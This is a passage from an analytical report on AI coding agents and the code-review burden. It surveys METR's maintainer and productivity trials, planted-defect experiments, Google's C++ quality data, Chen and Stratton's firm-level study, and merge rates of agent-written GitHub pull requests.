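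METR ranks these reasons by seriousness. A minor error, in the sense used here, depends instead on how few lines the repair needs, so each reason can cover both minor errors and larger ones:

| Reason for rejection | Could be a minor error | Would need more than a few lines |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | A wrong boundary in an otherwise correct fix | A fix for the wrong problem |
| Breaks other code | One unrequested line that another file can't handle | A redesign of a function that many files use |
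| Code quality | A name that breaks the project's convention | A long rewrite where a short fix would do |

The nearest thing to a measure of repair size in the study is a rating of how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. If every accepted patch was also rated above 80%, about a third of the AI patches that passed the tests but were rejected were nearly finished, compared with about half of the rejected human patches. That would mean maintainers thought most of the rejected AI patches needed more than finishing touches. But a patch with one wrong operator might get a low rating because it doesn't work, so the rating can't distinguish small repairs from large ones.

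Several features of the study probably make agents look worse than they would in daily use. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas the developers' patches had already been through review. The projects' automatic checks weren't running, because METR had to restore old versions of the code. A formatting tool or static analysis would have caught some of the style violations before a person saw them. The newest model tested is also more than a year old. Goel and colleagues found that recent agents left about as much unneeded code as developers did, which suggests that some of the quality problems have eased.

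Blind review can show how often a patch that passes its tests still needs work from a person. It could also show how long reviewers take to decide. METR asked the maintainers to record their review times and estimate how long they would have needed to write each patch themselves, but its published results include the decisions and progress ratings without these times.

### Estimating the work left to do

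METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, did give a time for the repairs. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The agent couldn't see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, and it passed them on 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

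Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and two had other quality problems. One also failed at its core task despite passing the tests.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four patches mergeable, and at least 15 minutes for any of them. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task, so finishing a patch that already passed its tests would take about a third as long as doing the task by hand. Most of the repair time would go on several modest fixes. Every patch had at least three of the five kinds of problem that METR looked for.

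One task asked for a function that slices text by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one. The agent's version began with three checks that raise an error if an argument has the wrong type, which the request hadn't mentioned and the maintainer's version didn't include. It also had a second function that listed every boundary between characters, where the maintainer had called a separate function to count them. Neither addition is obviously wrong, but a reviewer has to decide whether each belongs in the library.

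These estimates are rough, and they cover fixing faults but not finding them. METR's reviewers had the developer's finished patch beside the agent's, which makes faults much easier to see, and none of them had written the original patches. The tasks were also far bigger than those in the later maintainer study, with developers' patches averaging over 500 changed lines compared with about 17. This may be one reason none of the agent's patches were ready to merge.

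### Timing developers with and without AI

Adding estimated repair times together doesn't show whether an AI tool saves time overall. For that, researchers can let developers do real work and decide at random when they may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial for METR between February and June 2025. (Both also worked on the maintainer study, according to The Decoder.)

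The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured:

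**change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1**

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This estimate includes a correction the researchers made because the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A simple comparison of averages would have given 34%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts who forecast the result from a description of the trial also expected cuts, of 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning. METR (2025) later wrote that people's poor estimates of the speedup were a much more robust lesson than the slowdown. That seems right, because the slowdown was measured with particular tools that are now far out of date, while better tools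 wouldn't obviously correct developers' misjudgment of work they had just finished.

### Time spent checking AI output

The researchers also watched screen recordings and labelled the developers' activity in steps of about ten seconds. On 44 tasks where AI was allowed and the recordings were usable, developers spent about 9% of their time reading and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for the AI.

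If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9% of the time with AI is about 11 minutes of checking and cleaning up, more than half of the extra 19. But AI also reduced the share of time spent writing code and looking things up, so checking and cleaning up didn't necessarily cause half of the slowdown. The 9% is probably an undercount, because testing and debugging had their own label, which may have included time developers spent running AI-written code to see whether it worked.

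Developers spent some of their time on code they didn't keep. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and one spent at least an hour on a task with AI before discarding the changes and starting again by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer found and removed over-edits before any reviewer saw them, complaining of "weird changes in other parts of the code that cost me time".

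The trial timed the developer who wrote each pull request but not the colleague who reviewed it, so it didn't measure the burden on reviewers. The developer's time included work after review, which took about as long with AI as without, so reviewers don't seem to have sent AI-assisted work back for many more corrections. But developers produced 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI, so reviewers had more to read unless they skimmed.

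### Why the follow-up was inconclusive

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. By February 2026, when METR (2026) reported on it, 57 developers had contributed more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the original trial:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
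| Late 2025, ten from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These figures suggest that AI had started to save time, though both of the later intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours by hand.

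Holding back a single task like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the average time from 3.8 hours to two, or by 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial shows no effect. The real bias is surely smaller, since METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, but METR can't say how large it is.

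METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some did not finish all the tasks on which they couldn't use it, and one finished none of them. Agents also made tasks harder to time, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs can't easily say how long the first task took.

A later outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates the overall saving at about 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% under assumptions about the missing developers and tasks that the analyst chose to favour a large effect. Neither figure is a reliable measure of today's agents. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. In May 2026, METR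 (2026) used surveys instead, but warned that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

Even a perfect trial of this type would show only part of the review burden. Suppose an agent reduces a task from two hours of writing to 10 minutes of instructions and 50 minutes of checking. The trial would correctly show that the time had halved, but the developer would spend most of the remaining hour looking for the agent's mistakes. To measure the review burden, researchers have to time the checking separately, as Becker and colleagues did with their recordings, and count the mistakes developers catch.

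### Finding planted errors

METR did not report how many errors reviewers missed in any of its experiments, because nobody had a complete list of the errors. Researchers can get such a list by planting the errors themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers, and their average age was 25. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained why. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement.

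The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the advanced group had only seven people. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

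At a catch rate of 39%, reading code is worthwhile less often than at the usual 60%. In the earlier example with one error per 500 lines, an escaped error would have to take up 192 minutes, rather than 125, for reading to break even. The 39% is a poor guide to any particular error, however, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

In the task with the 75% rate, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A more useful check is a test with one charge and an equal refund, which reveals the error at once because the total should be zero.

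Dissanayake and colleagues went through the records of each task to see how far people got. They ran the tasks in two rounds and showed participants their results after the first:

| What the participant did | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
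| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without a targeted check.)

Nearly every participant did some checking. The most common problem was a check too general to reveal anything, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the participant ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the output meant. Participants did much better in the second round, even though they checked no more often, because more of them understood what they saw. Learning that they had missed something may have helped, as may practice with the software.

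The participants were also often confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. But of the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught, and only one said the opposite. A team deciding which reviews to repeat might therefore learn more by asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked than by asking how confident they are.

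Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when developers fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the repair, as well as finding it. Developers who noticed something odd would also naturally spend longer on the task. Those who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

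Participants seemed more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds, reviewers of good agents will probably be less careful, because those agents' failures are separated by long runs of correct work. In this experiment, two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, so participants had far more reminders to be careful than most reviewers get. However, some said they would have checked more if the task had mattered.

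### Other evidence on detection

Few other experiments measure how well people find errors in AI-written code without help. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study, who did no better than guessing on incorrect assertions, also judged how fully each assertion described what the function should do. Their judgments correlated only weakly (0.18) with the assertion's actual ability to catch bugs. In a pilot, people began to lose attention after ten short functions, so the researchers stopped there, which a reviewer with a long queue of pull requests can't do.

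The 39% detection rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is lower than the roughly 50% that Fregnan and colleagues' reviewers achieved on ordinary Java code. Differences in the tasks could easily explain the gap, so it doesn't show that AI's errors are harder to find than human ones.

The largest recent study with planted bugs, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,636 sessions in which 917 students on a beginners' course asked an AI for C programs. Whenever the AI's program was correct, the software replaced it with a version that contained a small bug, if it could produce a suitable one. The students saw which tests failed, so they knew that something was wrong and only had to find where. They were more likely to edit the code directly when the bug was planted than when their own instructions had caused the failure, and more likely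 to succeed on the next attempt. This fits the view that small errors are fairly easy to repair once a test has exposed them, but the study did not measure how many the students would have noticed by themselves.

In another student experiment, *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built an autocomplete tool that occasionally tested whether students were thinking about its suggestions. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on these tests, and those who spent longer on the suggestions did better. Accepting suggestions quickly may make students less attentive, or inattentive students may accept more of them.

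Extra information can help reviewers or mislead them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an automatic review found no more planted problems overall than those who worked without one, and found hardly any that the automatic review had missed. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, the labels on supposedly AI-written code included the instruction that produced it. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the instruction, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background, but it is unknown whether this helped them find faults.

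*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment that would fill much of this gap. Developers would review agents' changes with either the diff alone or the diff plus the original instruction, a short explanation, or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers would measure defects found, false alarms, time taken, and whether each decision to accept or reject was correct. As of October 2026, they had not run the experiment.

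## What company records show

The experiments above each followed at most a few dozen professionals. Company records cover millions of ordinary changes and include reviewers' comments, failed builds and the changes somebody later undid. Nobody knows how many errors those changes contain, so the records are better for measuring how much work review takes than how many errors it catches.

### AI-written C++ at Google

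Researchers often have to guess which code came from AI, as CodeRabbit did from commit messages. Google's programming tools record the source of each byte (roughly one character) as developers work. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to study 3.52 million changes that Google's developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Its detailed comparisons cover 10.46 million lines of C++, a language common in software that has to run fast.

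If an agent writes a 40-character line and the developer retypes ten of the characters, the line counts as 75% AI-written. If static analysis flags that line, three quarters of the warning counts against AI and one quarter against people. This is far more precise than labeling a whole pull request. But the AI category combines autocomplete, chat and agents, so the results don't give a rate for agents alone. The mix of tools and models also changed during the year, and weaker early models could account for some of the faults.

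AI's share of new code across Google's main languages rose from 29% to 69% over the year. Reviewers had more to say about the AI-written C++ changes:

| Measure | AI-written changes, relative to human ones |
|---|---|
| Comments the author must resolve before merging | 1.92 times |
| All comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
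| Faults that sanitizers found | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

(Sanitizers watch a running program for faults such as reading memory it shouldn't. A revert undoes a change after it has been merged.)

The AI-written changes were also much larger, with a median of 89 lines in three files, against 33 lines in two files for human-written changes. Longer changes give reviewers more to comment on, and Tran and colleagues describe these comparisons as unadjusted. Dividing by the 2.7-fold difference in size gives AI-written code about 30% fewer blocking comments per line, and about half as many comments of any kind per line. This calculation is crude because it mixes medians with other averages and comments don't grow in strict proportion to length. But the figures don't show that a reviewer would find more wrong with an AI-written change than with a human-written one of the same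 length.

AI-written functions were slightly shorter than human ones, with a median of 11 lines against 15, and about equally complex. The larger changes therefore probably contain more functions rather than longer ones. Whether the extra length is a burden depends on what those functions do. They could add features, or they could duplicate code that Google already had.

The lower revert rate is good news, especially for changes of this size. Perhaps the extra comments and failed builds led authors to fix the worst mistakes before merging. The rate may also be lower because 83% of the median AI-written change was new code, compared with 60% for human changes. Other parts of a program don't yet depend on new code, so a mistake in it is less likely to cause an emergency. People also revert a change only when they soon notice a serious problem, and hardly anyone would do so because of an outdated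 comment.

### Which faults were more common

Static analysis found that AI-written C++ was worse than human code in a few respects and slightly better in many others:

| Kind of warning | Rate in AI-written code, relative to human code |
|---|---|
| Outdated functions | 1.41 times |
| Needless copying and memory use | 1.39 times |
| Number handling and conversion | 1.25 times |
| Includes and header files | 1.15 times |
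| Dead, redundant or unused code | 0.97 times |
| Mistaken calls to other code | 0.93 times |
| Unclear code | 0.86 times |
| Naming and local documentation | 0.80 times |
| Use of memory after its owner has released it, and similar faults | 0.71 times |

Includes and copying made up 82% of the excess in the categories where AI-written code did worse. An include is a line at the top of a C++ file that brings in declarations from another file. Agents and other AI tools more often left in an include the file didn't need, or left out one it did. They also more often put full definitions into header files, where each of several parts of a program can get its own copy.

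A typical copying fault looks like this, with its repair:

```diff
 std::vector<Invoice> invoices = LoadInvoices();
-report.SetInvoices(invoices);
+report.SetInvoices(std::move(invoices));
```

The original line copies the list of invoices, even though the program doesn't use the first copy again. The repaired line passes the existing list instead. Both versions produce the same report, so ordinary tests pass either way. The repair changes a few characters.

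Small inefficiencies, such as a needless copy, can add up at Google's scale. Tran and colleagues compared about 6,000 functions written largely by AI with about 6,000 written mostly by people, matched by how much developers had edited them. Over the year, processor time grew about 5% more for the AI-heavy functions than for the human group, and memory use grew about 8% more. Part of the reason may be that the AI-written code used about twice as many loops and made fewer calls to the standard library's ready-made functions, which are usually faster. But this is a correlation, and the AI-heavy functions may have been doing different work.

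These warnings come from the final versions of the code, after authors and reviewers had made their corrections. The low rate of naming faults could therefore mean that AI tools name things well, or that reviewers corrected the names. The low rate of most kinds of correctness fault is also weak evidence that the logic is right, since static analysis misses errors such as a wrong boundary.

Code changes that went through longer reviews, or more rounds of review, didn't clearly contain less of the inefficient code afterward. That is a reason to use static analysis to find needless copies and have people look for the mistakes it can't find.

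Tran and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent about its usual faults helps. They took 50 functions that each had at least one efficiency warning, removed their bodies, and asked the agent to write them again. The original functions averaged 1.28 warnings. The agent's versions averaged 1.26 with no feedback, 1.22 with general advice, and 1.12 with advice about the specific kinds of fault, which is about a ninth fewer than with no feedback.

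Advice also improved the speed and memory score, from 0.294 to 0.385. A score of 0.5 means the new function is as efficient as the original and 0 means it is less efficient, so even with the best advice, the agent reduced efficiency more often than it improved it. The paper's remark that the preference for loops "vanishes" with good guidance is much stronger than this result supports.

### Firms before and after adopting agents

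The Google study compares AI-written and human-written changes within one company. Chen and Stratton study what happens to a whole firm when it adopts agents. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and task list updates.

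Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that have adopted agents with firms that haven't yet. Comparing a firm only with its own past would mix the effect of agents with everything else that changed. Suppose firm A adopts an agent in March and firm B in September. Between February and August, A goes from 100 pull requests a week to 130, and B goes from 100 to 107. B's 7 extra pull requests are an estimate of how many A would have added without the agent, so the estimated effect of the agent is 30 minus 7, or 23 pull requests a week.

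The method assumes that, without agents, early adopters would have followed the same trends as late adopters and firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption is partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and trial runs take longer at some firms than at others. But a firm with a growing backlog might hurry through these steps, and its number of pull requests and review times would then have risen even without the agent.

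In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Coding assistants had smaller effects, and only the 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. The paper's measure of finished work, the number of tasks that teams marked as resolved in Jira (a task tracker), rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increase could be due to chance. The estimate rules out an increase of more than 12%.

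To test the objection that teams might have started taking on bigger tasks, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that the average task had grown. They also found no clear evidence that firms had shrunk their engineering teams, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a cut of up to 13.8%.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that average review time rose 49% and comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

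For example, a team might submit 100 pull requests a month before adopting agents, with reviewers asking for changes on 13 and letting 87 through. After adopting agents, it might submit 123, with reviewers asking for changes on about 31 and letting 92 through. The team would be submitting 23 more pull requests, but only five more would pass without corrections. Most of the others would probably get merged eventually, but only after both the author and the reviewer had gone back to them.

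### What changed in the November version

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff summarises the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The sample now has 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The same figures appear in Software Architektur im Stream's German podcast episode about the study, *Produktivität mit KI* (2026).

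| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time (November: time from submission to approval) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved tasks | small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The new estimate for resolved tasks is higher than the 12% limit in the August version, so it is no longer right to say that agents produced more code but no more finished work. It is more accurate to say that finished work rose much less than the amount of code, if it rose at all. The data now cover five more months, so newer agents may explain the improvement. But the set of firms also changed, so the difference between the versions isn't a reliable measure of progress.

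The November version splits the delay into the wait for a reviewer, which grew by 59.9% per pull request, and the review itself, which took 58.5% longer. The total rose by slightly less than either part, presumably because the paper estimates each effect separately. Firms responded by moving people to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

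Moving people may not be enough, because review depends on knowing the code. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer was already familiar with the code. Woodruff concludes that hiring can't quickly fix the bottleneck, since new employees don't yet know the code. That seems right for the first few months, though they do learn it.

### More code or worse drafts

In Chen and Stratton's model, developers produce drafts and reviewers turn them into finished software. Agents can cause a bottleneck in two ways, by increasing the number of drafts or by lowering their quality. A simplified version of the arithmetic is:

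**review hours needed = pull requests × rounds per pull request × hours per round**

Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a month, each round of review takes half an hour, and 13% of pull requests need a second round. The team needs 56.5 hours of review a month (100 × 1.13 × 0.5). If it submits 23% more pull requests and 13% still need a second round, it needs 69.5 hours. If it still submits 100 but 25% need a second round, it needs 62.5 hours. With both changes, it needs about 77 hours, an increase of 36%.

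In this example, the extra volume adds more work than the extra corrections. But worse drafts can also make each round longer, because the reviewer has more mistakes to find and explain. If each round took 40 minutes instead of 30, the total would rise to 102.5 hours.

If the team has only 56.5 hours for review, the backlog grows every month under either cause, so a longer wait doesn't show which one is responsible. More pull requests of the same quality would make each one wait longer, but reviewers would have no obvious reason to spend longer on each, write more comments or send back a larger share. All three increased. According to Pipeline Mag, the size of pull requests didn't change significantly in the August version, so larger pull requests don't explain the increases there.

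This is fairly good evidence that drafts got worse, but reviewers becoming more suspicious could also explain the results. In Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, a false AI label alone made people look up to 60% longer, about as much as active review time rose here. A reviewer who can see that an agent wrote a pull request may also ask for changes they would have let a trusted colleague skip.

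Pipeline Mag reports that by March 2026 machine reviewers wrote 23.3% of all review comments in the sample. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and they were rare before firms adopted agents, human comments per pull request would have risen by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04). In that case, the increase in comments would be weak evidence about the quality of drafts. The rise in requests for changes is stronger evidence, as long as people made those requests.

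Other companies also report larger changes, which makes the size finding less certain. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by DX, another seller of engineering analytics, that linked AI use to a 64% increase in median pull request size. Houck also reports that developers at Meta submitted 51% more changes a month, each with about twice as many significant lines, and that reviewers got to a shrinking share of them within 24 hours. If agents usually make pull requests that much longer, reviewers would have more to do even if the code were as good as before.

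A better test would compare pull requests of the same size, on similar tasks, with reviewers who don't know whether an agent wrote them. The Google study has data on who wrote the code but doesn't adjust its review figures for pull request size. Chen and Stratton's study covers many firms, but its main results are averages across all of a firm's pull requests, whether or not an agent wrote them.

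More reviewers would help a firm handle a flood of good drafts. They would also help with poor drafts, but they would spend much of their time on corrections that a better agent, or an author who reads the change first, could have made unnecessary. Chen and Stratton also use the model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, Woodruff reports. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. Both figures depend on assumptions about five years of AI progress, so the gap between them is more useful than either number.

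### From lines written to software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds a similar gap without data from Jellyfish. It uses the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's internal records of which AI tools they used. It compares autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

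Finding a fair comparison group was difficult, because many developers without a recorded AI tool were probably using one privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The two had to have been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. This is how much each kind of activity grew with all the tools together:

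| Activity | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they can't release software directly. According to Pipeline Mag, a newer version of the study covers more than 500,000 developers. It still finds 30% more releases, but the increase in commits has grown from 180% to 240%.

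Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. At each stage, people have to work on the output of the previous one, for example by reviewing a pull request or preparing a release. The study estimates how easily extra AI output can replace that human effort, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, while at 1 or above, enough code can make up for any shortage of effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which suggests that extra code adds little without extra human effort.

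With equal weights on code and human effort, chosen here for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)**

With one unit of code and one unit of effort, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and no amount of code can raise it further. If that output goes through another stage with the same formula and fixed effort, the gain shrinks from 26% to 10%. The real gains are larger, partly because agents also help with some of the later stages.

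Most of the shrinkage happens before a reviewer is involved, between the 17.3-fold increase in lines and the 2.5-fold increase in pull requests. Developers may throw away much of what agents write, or agents may use more lines for the same feature. Only the drop from 2.5 to 1.3 comes after a pull request exists, and testing, product decisions and release schedules could all contribute to it along with review. For example, a team that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year even if each one contains twice as many features, so counting releases would miss that gain.

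Selection is a concern here too. A developer might start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, and would have written more code anyway. Matching on past activity doesn't fully solve this, because past activity may not reflect the upcoming project. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI and compared their autocomplete results with those of an earlier field experiment. Selection could produce the pattern in the table only if it affected lines of code much more than releases. This is possible at the start of a project, when developers have plenty to write and nothing to release.

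The study's app store data suggest that the extra releases weren't especially useful. More new apps came out from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. However, apps are a poor guide to the internal business software that many of Jellyfish's customers write, and the study doesn't measure software quality directly.

### New approval rules

Review can also slow down because a company changes its rules. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages at the engineer's company, which then started requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-generated code. The only senior engineer who could approve changes on the junior engineer's project looked at them about once a week.

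A rule like that could greatly increase the time to approval without any change in the quality of the average draft. It might also lead to more requests for changes if senior engineers have higher standards. The account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it is unknown how much such rules contributed to the overall results. The rule was a response to bad AI-written code, so it is partly an effect of poor quality. But it also applies to good changes and could stay in place after the agents improve.

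The firms in the sample may also review more carefully than most. They pay for software that tracks their engineers' work, and Woodruff points out that they are presumably more disciplined than the average company. Firms that do little review would have less of a bottleneck and might let more errors through.

### Why bug reports didn't clearly rise

In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimated change was slightly negative, although bugs might be expected to increase if agents produce more code and worse drafts. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams were approving AI-written code with hardly a look and shipping more bugs, but withdrew both claims after reading the study. Woodruff now thinks review is slow because reviewers are catching the mistakes.

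Google's lower revert rate and larger number of blocking comments fit this account, as does the rise in requests for changes. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one large company, found that reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat even though people reviewed less carefully. The company had told its developers to double their output with AI. They reached the target after ten months, and each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests. Automatic review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

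So a steady number of reported bugs doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the changes. The automatic reviewers at this company may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the developers may have checked their own changes better as they gained experience. More errors may also have got through without anyone noticing them yet. A wrong total on a monthly invoice report can go unnoticed for a long time, and the developer who finds it may fix it during another task without filing a bug report.

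"No significant change" in bugs means that they could still have risen modestly without the data showing it. Chen and Stratton count reports in a task tracker, so a misspelled label and a lost payment each count as one bug. They have no data on outages.

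## What public pull requests show

Chen and Stratton could report only averages across whole firms. On GitHub, anyone can read an individual public pull request, including the diff, the reviewers' comments and the corrections that followed. These records show what reviewers noticed and how they responded, but not the errors that everyone missed. Most of the data come from 2025.

### Finding agents' pull requests

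Researchers recognise agents' work by traces such as branch names and signatures. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) searched for branches (separate working versions of the code) whose names begin with `codex/` or `copilot/`, pull requests from the accounts of Devin and Google's Jules, and the signature "Generated with Claude Code".

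The largest collection is the AIDev dataset, with 932,791 pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) provides comments, reviews and commits for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, all from projects with more than 100 stars. (A star is a GitHub user's bookmark, and a rough measure of popularity.) Codex wrote 21,799 of the pull requests in this subset and Claude Code only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so an average over the subset mostly reflects Codex. The data end on 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

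Agents do most of their public work outside popular projects. In Popescu and colleagues' sample from June to August 2025, 75.3% of Codex's pull requests were in projects with no stars, and 2.4% were in projects with at least 100. For pull requests without signs of an agent, the figures were 40.5% and 25.0%.

AI use that leaves no mark is missing too. Developers can switch off Claude Code's signature, and code pasted from a chat assistant has none, so some of this work ends up in the "human" group. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026) checked AIDev's human comparison group and removed 1,044 pull requests that came from bots or AI agents, which left 5,574. Such mislabelling makes agents and people look more alike than they are.

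A pull request on GitHub also doesn't show any work the developer did before opening it. Farrag (2026) explains in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Claude Code and Codex pull requests, and most of Cursor's, appear under the developer's own account. The developer may have read the agent's code, thrown away two attempts and corrected a third before opening the pull request.

### How often projects merge them

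*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the fairest comparison of merge rates. It matches 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of the others.

Other samples have lower rates:

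| Sample | Closed pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, projects with at least 10 stars | 567 | 83.8% |
| Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and Cursor, at least 100 stars | 9,427 | 72.3% |
| All five AIDev agents, at least 500 stars | 11,048 | 61.3% |
| Bug fixes by the AIDev agents except Codex, at least 100 stars | 3,225 | 53.6% |

The second row comes from *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026), the third from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), and the fourth from *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026). These three studies appeared later, but their data end in August 2025, so the falling rates don't mean that agents got worse. The samples contain different agents, projects and tasks. Devin alone makes a large difference.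 In Peralta and colleagues' sample, projects merged 63.1% of pull requests, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Without Devin's pull requests, the rate would be 68.0%.

### Why merge rate is a poor measure of reliability

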